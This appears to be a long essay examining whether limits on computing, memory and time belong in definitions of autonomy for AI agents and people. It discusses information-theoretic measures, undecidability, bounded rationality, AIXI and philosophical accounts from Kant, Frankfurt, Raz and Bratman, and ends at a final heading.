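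If the left lamp is the system and the right lamp its environment, the score is zero in both cases, because the right lamp's current state already gives away the left lamp's next one. That is the wrong result if the left lamp has the flasher. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the environment and using

A* = I(S′; S)

This gives one bit, but it gives one bit in both cases, and so it is wrong if the left lamp is only copying.

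An experiment can show whether the left lamp has the flasher or copies the right lamp. Someone briefly forces the left lamp into the wrong state, then lets go. If it has the flasher, its next state will be the opposite of the forced one, but if it copies the right lamp, its next state will be unaffected. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure along these lines, for systems whose interaction structure is known. When Albantakis applied a causal version to her agents, the scores varied considerably even among agents that had evolved for the same task. She concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy.

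Even the causal version does not handle every case. Consider a one-bit system that flips its bit when the environment's coin shows 1 and keeps it otherwise. A is then one bit, while A* is zero, because the system's state alone does not help predict its next state. By the same reasoning, the environment also has one bit of influence, although there is only one bit to explain. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that such joint effects remain a problem, since neither the system nor the environment alone causes the result.

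All these calculations assume that someone has already drawn the boundary between the system and its environment. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues called this distinction only "seemingly innocent". Krakauer and colleagues try to find the boundary from the data, by moving variables from the environment into the system for as long as this raises its autonomy. They show that neither A nor A* can fall when the boundary widens. So if we count an agent's external database as part of the agent, the agent's score will stay the same or rise. That would be an odd result if autonomy depended on having little memory. But the proof concerns only where we draw the boundary around existing parts, so it does not show how an agent would behave if someone gave it a new database.

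Another measure, G-autonomy, has a similar basis. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) describes it as how much a variable's own past helps to predict its future, compared with predictions from external variables. Because G-autonomy compares how good predictions are, it can be defined without reference to the resources the variable uses.

### Autonomy as undecidability

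Under the measures so far, a predictable system can still be autonomous. The system that flips its own bit has the highest possible score, yet anyone who sees its current state can predict its whole future. Azadi (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*. He argues that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

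According to Azadi's definition, an agent is autonomous if and only if:

- it maintains and updates internal states that its immediate inputs do not wholly determine;
- its internal logic helps to generate its actions, so that outside stimuli do not fully fix them;
- it can read from and write to its environment.

The definition does not mention resources, and Azadi says it presupposes no specific computing power. Computing power comes in with his four theorems:

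1. An autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation that a computer can do in principle.
2. For every autonomous agent, there is at least one property for which the question "will it ever reach a state with this property?" is undecidable.
3. If such a question is undecidable, the system's behaviour from some starting states is computationally irreducible. This means that there is no significantly quicker way to learn the outcome than to run the process.
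4. Living systems with several interacting "organic codes", such as the genetic code, are computationally irreducible.

The proof of the first theorem uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a control unit with a few states reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Azadi matches the control unit's states to the agent's internal states, the machine's instructions to the agent's decision rule, and the tape to the environment. The agent's goal is the state in which the machine accepts its input. The second theorem follows from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

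The endless tape is a problem because no physical machine has unlimited memory. A machine with n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and nothing disturbs it, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Someone who ran it until the first repetition would know everything it would ever do. With 300 bits, the number of states has 91 digits, so nobody could run through them all, but undecidability concerns what is possible in principle. Azadi includes a lemma to the same effect for weaker machines, including finite automata.

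If the environment serves as the tape, the agent itself can be finite, but the environment must provide endless storage. A deadline also removes the undecidability, even with endless storage. There may be no general method for determining whether an agent will ever reach its goal, but someone can determine whether it will do so by noon by running a copy up to noon and checking.

If the theorems were right, a finite memory would rule out autonomy rather than be part of it. An unlimited planner with endless memory might count as autonomous, but a laptop in a finite room would not. Azadi acknowledges that his framework "often assumes unbounded computational resources" although real systems work under strict constraints, and he leaves the effect of those constraints to future work. This is a large concession, because the central theorem doesn't apply unless there is unbounded memory somewhere.

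Even if agents have an endless tape, the theorems probably do not follow from the definition. The thermostat with two switching temperatures senses the room, heats it and keeps an internal state that helps determine its actions, so it arguably meets all three conditions. But it is not Turing-complete, because it cannot write symbols on a tape, move along the tape and read them back. Azadi has shown that some agents that fit his definition could be Turing-complete, but the theorem is true only if all of them are. Adding the condition about "arbitrary goals" might fix this, because an agent that could achieve any goal could finish any given computation. The computing power would then come from the goals rather than from autonomy, though, and Azadi's second theorem omits that condition.

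Undecidability also occurs in systems that are clearly not autonomous. One of Azadi's examples of an irreducible process is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With an endless row, Rule 110 is Turing-complete, yet it has no goals and no environment to act on. So undecidability could at best be a necessary condition for autonomy and, contrary to Azadi's hope, would not by itself separate autonomous systems from others.

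His formal condition for irreducibility has a separate flaw. It requires the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, given the input, to be at least about as large as the number of steps the process takes. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. But the process is itself such a program, and a ten-line program can run for a year. Any deterministic process that runs for long enough, including Rule 110, therefore fails the condition. The intuitive idea of irreducibility is unaffected, but stating it properly means counting the time a predictor needs instead of the length of its program.

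The argument from undecidability to irreducibility also fails, because a question about a system can be undecidable even if a shortcut gives the system's state on any chosen date. Someone with that shortcut could still not be sure whether something would ever happen, since there would always be later dates to check.

Azadi also holds that AI systems cannot have genuine autonomy, however complex they are, because they are confined to algorithms. He bases this claim on Johannes Jaeger's work rather than on his own definition of autonomy, which a simple program with memory and sensors would seem to meet.

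### Unpredictable to whom?

Azadi concludes that unpredictability is part of true autonomy. If this unpredictability came from undecidability, it would be objective, because no computer, however fast, can answer an undecidable question. But real agents with finite memory are not unpredictable in this sense. They can only be hard to predict, and how hard depends on who is trying. Azadi writes that an irreducible system generates new information "relative to any resource-bounded observer", which puts the resource limit in the observer.

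The removal test can also be applied to the observer, by giving the observer a faster computer and leaving the agent unchanged. Suppose a competitor has a perfect copy of Karpathy's overnight coding agent, including the training script and every random number it will use, and hardware that runs everything ten times as fast. Even if there is no shortcut through the night's work, the copy can run every step in about an hour, while the original takes ten and a half. If both start at 10 p.m., the competitor will know soon after 11 which edits the agent will have kept by morning.

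The original agent still makes the same guesses and keeps the same edits for the same reasons. If autonomy meant being unpredictable, the agent would have lost some autonomy when the competitor switched on the copy, and would regain it if the copy crashed.

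## Limits on computing, memory and time

Giving an observer a faster computer changes nothing inside the agent, but giving the agent one might, because a limit on thinking affects what the agent has to decide. Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions at each step and wants to plan twelve steps ahead. At a billion plans a second, it would need 1,000 seconds, almost 17 minutes, to evaluate all 10¹² possible plans.

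If the agent has only one second, it can evaluate only a thousandth of the plans, so it must select what to consider. It could consider all ten actions but look only nine steps ahead, which takes exactly a second. Or it could look all twelve steps ahead but consider only five actions at each step, which takes about a quarter of a second; six actions would take more than two seconds. A machine a thousand times as fast could evaluate every twelve-step plan in one second, but it would need about three years to plan twenty steps ahead. The unlimited planner never has to select, so it may lack something that autonomy requires.

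### The case for including cognitive limits

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. In the classical theory of choice, a decision-maker compares all the options and takes the best one. Simon thought that people could rarely do this. Someone selling a house, for example, may instead decide on a price she would be happy with and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this "satisficing". *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope fleeing a predator. If the antelope stopped to compare every possible escape route, the predator would probably eat it first.

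Simon's theory is about rationality, but it suggests an argument about autonomy. An agent can direct itself only if its situation leaves something for it to decide. An unlimited planner's goals and information determine what it does, unless several actions are equally good. Two limited planners with the same goals and information might choose differently, because one looked further ahead and the other considered more actions. Each would have contributed something of its own to the choice, which was possible only because neither could consider everything. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly explains human planning partly by people's limited time to deliberate.

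With unlimited computing, for example, Karpathy's overnight coding agent could try every edit up to some length, so it would have nothing left to decide.

The AI researcher Pei Wang actually puts cognitive limits into a definition, though it is a definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information system to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. In a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in the collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response*, he breaks this insufficiency down into three conditions:

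- The system has a finite capacity for processing information.
- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with its own deadline.
- It is open to novel tasks, including ones it doesn't yet know how to do.

"Insufficient" means more than "limited". A pocket calculator has a tiny memory, but it is sufficient for the sums the calculator accepts, and the calculator rejects the others. Wang argues in *Intelligence under restriction* that most AI systems are like this, with resources that are limited but sufficient for the only goals they attempt. If an ordinary algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, it gives no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. A system that met Wang's real-time condition could give some answer whenever the user needed one.

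In another of Wang's examples, someone tries to save a file to a full disk, and the person, not the computer, has to decide what to delete. A computer that made room by working out which files mattered least would surely be more autonomous. But the full disk only gives it an opportunity to show this ability. If the disk had unlimited space, nobody would have to delete anything, and the computer would need no more help than before.

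Wang also argues that if a system has sufficient knowledge and resources, its designer can specify the task as a computation and run an algorithm, and calling this intelligence would add little. Wang thinks it is fair that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, though AI researchers often complain about this. Solving the problem took intelligence only until someone knew how to do it, after which computation was enough.

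A parallel argument about autonomy is that an agent running a complete, known procedure does not direct itself, because its designer has already decided what it will do. Russell and Norvig said something similar about the clock that would adjust itself in Australia. But the clock lacked autonomy because its maker already knew about the trip, and making it faster or slower would not change that. Wang combines knowledge and resources in one assumption, but the removal test has to separate them. With unlimited computing, an agent would have infinite capacity and deadlines would not limit its thinking, but it could still face novel tasks.

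### Resource management as a sign of autonomy

Openness to novelty is also central to *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgason, 2012), the review on which Wang was commenting. Cognitive architectures are large software systems that combine abilities such as memory, reasoning and planning in one agent. Thórisson and Helgason compare several of them by how autonomous they are, and begin by distinguishing autonomy from automation. A washing machine is automatic once somebody has started it, and even a car that drove itself from Boston to San Francisco might be only automatic rather than autonomous.

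Thórisson and Helgason describe autonomous systems as performing tasks while both the tasks and the environment vary in unforeseen ways. The systems do this by learning and adapting, so that they get better at achieving their high-level goals. Thórisson and Helgason say that this is not a formal definition. Their description includes no limit on computing, memory or time, but it implies that somebody's knowledge is limited, because otherwise every variation would be foreseen.

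Their main example, which introduces resource limits, is a robot explorer that might have to work on Mars, in the Sahara, in the Amazon jungle or in the deep ocean. Neither the robot nor its makers know in advance where it will go. It has general knowledge and the goals of exploring and surviving, but it must learn on arrival which of its motors and limbs work best there. Its energy, processing capacity and time are limited, and a threat may leave it very little time to act. Since its sensors collect more data than it can process, it has to attend to some of the data and ignore the rest.

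Thórisson and Helgason draw four themes from this example: real-time operation, resource management, learning, and meta-learning (learning how to learn). Real-time operation means keeping up with events in the surrounding world. Resource management mostly means setting priorities among data, tasks and goals. They call the four themes "a good set of indicators for the level of autonomy", which makes resource management a sign or rough measure of autonomy rather than a defining condition. They also say that autonomy is conceivable without meta-learning, so at least one of the four is not part of what they mean by the word.

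Thórisson and Helgason's criticism of an architecture called Soar is useful for the removal test. In each cycle, Soar takes in data, searches its memory for relevant knowledge and selects an action. If it gets stuck, it sets a subgoal and works on that first, which can make the cycle much longer. They object that Soar's design assumes abundant computing power. Soar has no mechanism for controlling its attention, because it is supposed to be able to process all incoming data. Adding processors would not help much, since the cycle largely runs one step at a time. They conclude that Soar cannot operate in real time even in principle.

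Suppose instead that Soar's cycles took no time at all, however much data came in. Its designers' assumption would then be true, so Soar would never fall behind and would hardly need to control its attention. Thórisson and Helgason also object that Soar cannot improve its own learning methods because its designers fixed them, and this objection would still apply. So if an agent had unlimited computing, its learning and meta-learning could still indicate how autonomous it was, but its management of computing resources could not.

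None of the nine commentaries on the review makes a resource limit a defining condition of autonomy. Vassilis Cutsuridis comes closest. He thinks robots that can perceive, reason and act will not operate autonomously in the real world until they can also manage their resources and work in real time. But he is discussing what real robots need. Włodzisław Duch gives the example of software agents that explore the websites of scientific journals, collect results and use them to build models of organisms. These agents plan and pursue goals, and Duch says they "work in an autonomous fashion" although they do not have to operate in real time.

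Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose definition Wooldridge and Jennings had used, objects that the review neglects motivation. He says that resources are only means to an agent's goals, and that although scarce resources may force an agent to choose, it chooses between goals. He thinks it is crucial that these goals come from the agent's own motives. Wang supports the emphasis on limited resources, but his three conditions define intelligence rather than autonomy. He complains that the review should have made its notion of autonomy clearer, but does not offer one of his own.

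In their reply, Thórisson and Helgason go further than in the review, describing the four functions, including meta-learning, as "necessarily implied from the requirement of autonomy". Yet they also say that they are "not interested in defining autonomy per se". They insist on the four functions because they find it very hard to see how anyone could build a system that learns and works in the real world without them. Resource management may therefore be necessary for autonomy without being part of its definition.

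Managing resources is an ability, and a resource limit is a circumstance that makes the ability useful. A good swimmer who moves to the desert can still swim. Similarly, a planner with unlimited resources could be able to ration its thinking and never need to. A definition of autonomy could therefore require this ability without requiring that the agent's resources be limited.

A later technical report involving both researchers, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013), makes this separation explicit. It defines an autonomous system as one that is "operationally and semantically closed". Operational closure means that the system maintains and reorganises its own components by running. For example, it adds a component when it learns something and deletes one that performs badly. Semantic closure means that it controls this reorganisation for a purpose. In the report,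 autonomy also means freedom from outside interference, especially from the system's designers.

Nivel and colleagues discuss limits only after giving this definition. The system's mission restricts it, and so does its architecture, which prevents it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations. Any real system also has limited computing power, time, memory and knowledge. They therefore call what they are building "bounded autonomy". They agree with Wang that intelligence involves insufficient resources, but they treat the limits as restrictions on an autonomy they have already defined.

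### The case against

The argument from Simon's theory does not adequately distinguish selecting what to think about from selecting what to do. An unlimited planner can evaluate all 10¹² plans but still carry out only one. If it selects that plan because of its own goals, it controls its choices at least as well as an agent that ran out of time after considering a thousandth of them. Its choice is independent even if another planner with the same goals and information would choose the same plan, just as two people can independently work out the same sum and get the same answer.

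An agent with only one second to choose may still have no control over which actions it considers. Its programmer might have told it always to consider the first five on a list. The time limit forces some selection, but it does not make that selection the agent's own.

With unlimited computing, the coding agent could try every edit and would have nothing left to decide, because its goal came from Karpathy. Similarly, the factory robot's only motivation was hunger, so it would have had no goals of its own if its battery never ran down. If the coding agent could also decide what was worth improving, it would still have to decide that after trying every edit. Time limits can give an agent more small decisions, but a definition of autonomy can require control over choices or goals without requiring any particular number of decisions.

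Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object to resource limits in definitions of intelligence. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They consider four definitions that add a resource condition, including Wang's and one by Allen Newell and Simon, who wrote of appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing is a fundamental and unavoidable part of reality, every agent has this limit and a definition need not mention it. Otherwise, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

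Legg and Hutter add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They call getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computing a key goal of AI, but they don't think efficiency is part of the definition of intelligence.

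These examples are less damaging to Wang than they seem. His condition is not superfluous, because it excludes calculators and most existing software, and Legg and Hutter suggest only that the other three definitions may be superfluous. The vastly more powerful machines would still satisfy his definition if they had finite capacity and faced tasks too hard for them. A counterexample would require a machine with no limit at all, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about one. The rat is not a counterexample either, since its brain is certainly limited, but it is a better objection to measuring intelligence by efficiency.

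Some of these points also apply to autonomy. Adding a clause about finite computing to its definition would probably exclude no real agent. As in the rat example, if two robots control their choices equally well, the one with the smaller processor is not more autonomous. Computing power should therefore not be part of the scale for measuring autonomy, although it may help explain a robot's score.

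The example of the powerful machines applies less easily to autonomy than to intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability to succeed, and extra computing usually helps an agent succeed. Autonomy is control over one's own goals or choices, which extra computing need not increase. A servant who becomes cleverer, for example, may still have to follow orders. Someone could therefore agree that the machines would be extremely intelligent but deny that they would be autonomous. That person would need a separate reason to think that unlimited thinking destroys self-direction, and the argument about selecting plans does not supply one.

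### AIXI, an agent with no limit on computing

Legg and Hutter also give a formal definition of intelligence, which they can apply to an agent with unlimited computing. An agent π interacts with an environment μ. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

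The formula has no term for the agent's memory, energy or thinking time. Legg and Hutter say the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". They do restrict the environments to ones a computer could simulate, so that agents can be tested on a computer.

An imaginary agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it gives each possible environment a starting probability, with more weight for simpler ones. It updates these probabilities using everything that has happened so far. Before each action, it considers every possible future interaction and its probability, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, which AIXI uses to measure simplicity. Even if there were, calculating the expected rewards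 accurately would be infeasible in practice.

AIXI is a mathematical example of an unlimited planner that still has to learn, so by Russell and Norvig's criterion it could be highly autonomous. It could make disastrous mistakes, like the planner that could not see the falling cargo door.

Wang replies that AIXI is the wrong ideal. A theory may leave out details, but in his view limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence, so a theory of intelligence must include them. He also argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

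The house seller example shows that he is right about this. Suppose a program accepts the first offer above a fixed price. On a computer a thousand times as fast, it would accept the same offer sooner, but it still wouldn't compare all the offers. Other systems may converge on the ideal as their resources grow. Legg and Hutter mention Ben Goertzel's claim that an AI system he was developing could, with sufficient resources, perform arbitrarily well by a closely related standard. Whether a system converges depends on how its designer intended it to use extra resources.

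Wang's point is a good reason not to judge every limited agent by how closely it resembles AIXI. It also supports the earlier caution about relaxing a limit gradually. But two agents can differ fundamentally and both be autonomous. Wang says that limited and unlimited systems differ "no matter which one" better fits the label "intelligence". If so, the difference cannot determine which system fits that label or which is autonomous.

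AIXI's reward comes from the environment, which is a separate obstacle to calling it autonomous. Legg and Hutter say that the goal is "implicit in the environment". AIXI has no motivations that generate goals, so by Luck and d'Inverno's definition it is an agent but not an autonomous one. The same would be true of a small learning program on a laptop that pursued the same reward, so reducing AIXI's computing power would not make it autonomous. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition does not depend on where goals come from, so AIXI could meet it as it is, provided that nobody intervened in its actions. An unlimited planner with its own motivations is a fairer test, because only its computing power is unusual.

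### A resource limit as a setting

AIXI and the house seller differ so much in design that it is hard to compare them while changing only their resources. Ortega and Braun offer a decision rule that makes such a comparison easy. They start from the idea that every real agent is a physical system and that changing its state takes work. Setting one bit, for example, could mean pushing a gas molecule that might be anywhere in a box into one half of it. At room temperature this takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a tiny amount, and other physical devices need more.

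In their rule, the agent starts with a prior probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, which represents what it would do without further thought. Each option has a payoff U(x). The agent then chooses x with probability

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the "resource parameter". A higher β means that thinking is cheaper, so the agent can afford to move further from its prior behaviour. The rule gives the best trade-off between the expected payoff and the cost of changing the probabilities, which is 1/β times the amount of information the change requires.

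Suppose there are two options, with payoffs of 1 and 0, and the agent is initially equally likely to choose either. The probability that it chooses the better option is then e^β / (e^β + 1):

| Resource parameter β | Probability of the better option | Information used to change the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 bits |
| Limit as β grows without bound | 1 | 1 bit |

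With no resources, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 5 it chooses wrongly about once in 150 decisions. As β approaches infinity, the errors disappear and Ortega and Braun's rule becomes the classical one, in which the agent always takes the best option. The earlier *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) also recovers the classical solutions when the cost of resources becomes negligible.

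Researchers have given β several meanings. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018), a paper about financial markets, presents it as a degree of rationality. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) relates it to the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one. With two equally likely options, an agent finds the better one half the time if it draws once at random, three-quarters of the time if it draws twice, and more than 99% of the time if it draws seven times. These figures only roughly match the table, but they show how a little more sampling can have the same effect as a higher β.

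The same paper says that resource parameters also reflect how much control an agent has over a variable. If control over outcomes is part of self-direction, a larger β makes the agent more self-directed. Vincent Müller's *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (2012) describes autonomy as relative and a matter of degree, and a parameter like β could help explain differences in degree. But if an agent becomes more autonomous with every increase in β, a low β can hardly be what makes it autonomous.

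In Ortega's rule, the parameter β sets the resource limit, and it can vary while the formula and the agent's options, payoffs and prior stay the same. Ortega's doctoral thesis, *A unified framework for resource-bounded autonomous agents interacting with unknown environments*, also uses "autonomous" and "resource-bounded" as separate terms. The first part covers the design of autonomous systems by the classical theory, which ignores the resources that computing uses. The second part introduces "resource-bounded" agents for problems that take those resources into account. The adjective "resource-bounded" would be redundant if autonomous agents were resource-bounded by definition.

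A defender of cognitive limits could reply that raising β weakens the influence of the agent's habits, represented by its prior probabilities, and that these habits may be what made its behaviour its own. In the limit, they matter only when options tie for best. But reducing β makes payoffs matter less, and at zero the agent acts on habit alone, even when another option would serve its goals far better. If self-direction includes acting on one's own goals, this is a greater loss than the loss of habit.

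The rule cannot show that resource limits are merely a setting in every agent, because Ortega and Braun designed it so that more resources always lead to better choices, which is not true of the program that sells houses. It is also a theory of choice rather than of autonomy, and it does not explain where the payoffs came from. An agent could have a very high β and still pursue only someone else's goals.

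One clear case is enough for the question of definition, though. Suppose an agent generates its own goals, nobody controls its choices, and it chooses by Ortega's rule. At β = 5 it fails to take the better option about once in 150 decisions. It is hard to see how removing those errors could end its autonomy. The more serious difficulty arises when an agent has too little computing for its goals to affect what it does. A definition may need to require some minimum ability to think, which an unlimited planner would easily have.

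## Self-government in philosophy and the finite agent

Most philosophical accounts treat autonomy as self-government, in which a person acts on principles, values or plans that are their own. The failures these accounts address, such as acting on a craving one wishes one did not have, can occur even in an agent that never miscalculates. The people they describe all have limited memory and think at a limited speed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that nobody disputes such facts, but that philosophers disagree about how far they should shape philosophical theories.

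### Kant and the holy will

Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), defines autonomy as the will's property of being a law to itself. A will lacks autonomy if it takes its law from something else, such as an object of desire. Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even customers too inexperienced to notice being cheated, can illustrate the difference. If the shopkeeper does this because honesty is good for business, his rule depends on his desire for profit and would change if cheating paid better. If he does it because he could not accept cheating as a law for everyone, he is following a law that comes from his own reason.

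The shopkeeper experiences this law as a command because he also has needs and desires that may conflict with it. Kant contrasts the human will with a holy will, such as God's, which has no desires that could conflict with reason. Telling a holy will what it ought to do would be pointless, because it necessarily does that already. Morality therefore takes the form of commands for human beings because they are finite.

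A holy will is still autonomous by Kant's definition. He describes it as a will whose principles necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he extends the moral law to the infinite being as well as to finite ones. He imagines a community where rational beings make laws for themselves and one another. Its head would have to be completely independent, with no needs and no limit on its power to carry out its will. *Stoic Autonomy* therefore describes the lawgivers Kant mostly wrote about correctly when it calls them "finite", but he does not require a being to be finite to make laws.

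Autonomy in Kant's sense depends on where the law comes from, so a holy will can be autonomous even though it has no contrary desires to resist. Even if self-government did require something to govern, that would show only that an autonomous agent needs desires that can conflict with its reason. An unlimited planner could have those. It could foresee every consequence of breaking a promise and still be tempted to break it. And if it used all its computing power merely to get what it wanted, it would lack autonomy in Kant's sense for the same reason as the shopkeeper who is honest for profit.

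### Endorsing one's own desires

In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one of them also wants this desire not to move him, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he rejects. The other is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt argued that people have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. On the account of autonomy that grew out of his work, people govern themselves when they act on desires that they endorse in this way.

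This starts a regress, which *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013) describes. If a desire is fully mine only because I have a second-order desire in its favour, what makes the second-order desire fully mine? A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so would each one above it.

Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination or manipulation. This holds at every level, so although most people lose track after three or four, extra capacity would not solve the problem. An unlimited planner could have an endless series of desires, each in favour of the one below, but a hypnotist might have implanted the whole series.

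Frankfurt later ended the regress without adding levels. Millgram reports that Frankfurt held that people can be satisfied with their state of mind, meaning they have no disposition to change it. Both an unlimited planner and someone with a very poor memory could be satisfied in this sense.

Human limits affect how much reflection an account of autonomy can require. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that theories based on rational self-appraisal face a dilemma, because undemanding ones have fatal counterexamples and demanding ones exclude people we consider autonomous. It proposes instead that people are autonomous when their actions flow from their substantive commitments. An account of human autonomy should not require more reflection than humans can manage, but an agent that could manage more would still meet the requirement.

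### Values that nobody chose

A similar regress concerns where a person's values came from. In Galen Strawson's version of the argument, people are ultimately responsible for the way they are only if they chose to be that way. They must have based that choice on earlier values, which they must also have chosen, and so on without end. No finite being can have made infinitely many choices. Noggle (2005) connects infinite regress with the finite self in the subtitle of *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, "Infinite Regresses, Finite Selves, and the Limits of ...".

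Every human self is finite in that it began at some time, so it must have started with values it had not chosen. If autonomy required people to have created themselves completely, nobody would be autonomous. This suggests replacing that requirement with a weaker one, for example that people's later values develop from their earlier ones without manipulation.

Finitude makes complete self-creation impossible for us, but an agent without this limit would be little better off. Suppose someone switches on an unlimited planner at noon. It chooses its values one second after noon based on values it chose at half a second, which it based on values it chose at a quarter of a second, and so on. Because its thinking takes no time, it can fit infinitely many choices into that second, each based on an earlier one. But a different planner could have made an equally endless series of choices in favour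 of the opposite values, and nothing in either series explains why the planner made that series and not the other. So even for an unlimited agent, we would need an account of autonomy that does not require complete self-creation.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives the paradox a different form. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out the implications of who I already was. If they don't, the change is something that happens to me, not something I do. Her solution is that what I do now can depend on values I will fully have only later. Someone who takes a class in order to learn to love opera is acting for a value of this kind. She doesn't fully know what loving opera is like, and a planner with unlimited resources that could work this out in advance might never have to aspire to a value in quite this way. But aspiration is only one way of acquiring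 values, and Callard is explaining how people can change themselves, which is more than self-government requires.

### An adequate range of options

Resources matter most directly in Joseph Raz's account. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he says that an autonomous life requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the condition about options with two people who, he thinks, don't have autonomous lives. One has fallen into a pit, where he has enough to eat but only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. The other is on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so her life depends on almost every choice she makes and she can never think about anything except escaping from it.

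More resources would help both the man, who needs a ladder, and the woman, who needs a strong wall. In real life, poverty can leave people with nothing to decide except how to get through the week. Raz's definition therefore does contain a resource condition, but it is only a minimum, which someone with unlimited money or time would also meet.

Unlimited computing power would not by itself make an agent autonomous. An unlimited planner in the hunted woman's place could work out the best escape route instantly and spend the rest of the time thinking about philosophy. But if it had to keep fleeing, it would still have very little choice about what to do.

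Raz also thinks that autonomous people partly create their own lives by choosing among worthwhile pursuits that they cannot combine. This might seem to require an upper limit on resources after all, since someone with unlimited time could be a monk for a thousand years, then raise a family, then take up the violin, and never have to give up anything. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, makes the related observation that people have too many goods to pursue and too little time in a finite life.

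However, people also have to give things up for reasons other than shortage of time. Suppose a friend tells a journalist a secret that the public ought to know. The journalist can keep the secret or publish it, but she cannot do both, even if she lives forever. An immortal would therefore still have some of the choices that matter to Raz, though probably fewer than we have.

### Bratman's planning agent

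Raz's conditions don't explain how people with enough options come to govern their own lives. Michael Bratman argues that they do so largely by planning, and his explanation of planning starts from people's limited capacity to think.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) contrasts real agents with an idealised one much like the unlimited planner. The longer a real agent thinks, the more likely it is that changes in the world will make its conclusions out of date, so it does better to settle some matters in advance.

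Suppose a woman decides to read a certain book today. She can now stop comparing other ways to spend her day and work out how to get the book. Her plan is only partial, because she can decide later whether to borrow or buy the book, which route to take and how to pay. The plan also rules out some options. If it includes paying in cash, she should not spend all her cash at lunch, but if she has not decided how to pay, she can.

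Bratman and colleagues propose a design for artificial agents that works the same way. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, so the agent does not have to spend time weighing them. A second mechanism overrides the filter for certain unexpected problems and opportunities. The plans no longer save much thinking if this mechanism is triggered too readily, and the agent carries on with plans it ought to reconsider if it is triggered too rarely.

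An agent could do all this without governing itself, for instance by efficiently carrying out plans that it didn't care about. Bratman therefore adds policies, which are plans for a class of occasions. Some policies determine what will count as a reason and how much weight it will have. Millgram gives the example of a hiring committee that decides to give an applicant's field a lot of weight and the applicant's rank none. A person might similarly have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge. She may still feel the desire strongly, but she has settled what part it can play in her decisions.

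Policies like these can last for years, and they connect what a person does at one time with what she does at another. For Bratman, they help make up her standpoint on practical questions. She governs herself at a given time when this standpoint guides her thought and action. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) adds that the standpoint must be coherent enough to give her a clear position.

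The account also cannot appeal to a little person in the head who directs everything else. In *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005), Bratman starts from explanations that cite only a person's attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A policy about reasons gets its authority from its role in organising the person's life over time, so she does not need a further policy to endorse it. But the policy must support its own use and not conflict with her other policies about reasons.

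Bratman's explanation begins with the agent's limited thinking, but his description of self-government requires only that a suitable standpoint guide the agent. As Millgram points out, Bratman offers the planning agent as one model of self-government and leaves open whether a differently organised mind could govern itself too.

### What an unlimited planner would still have to settle

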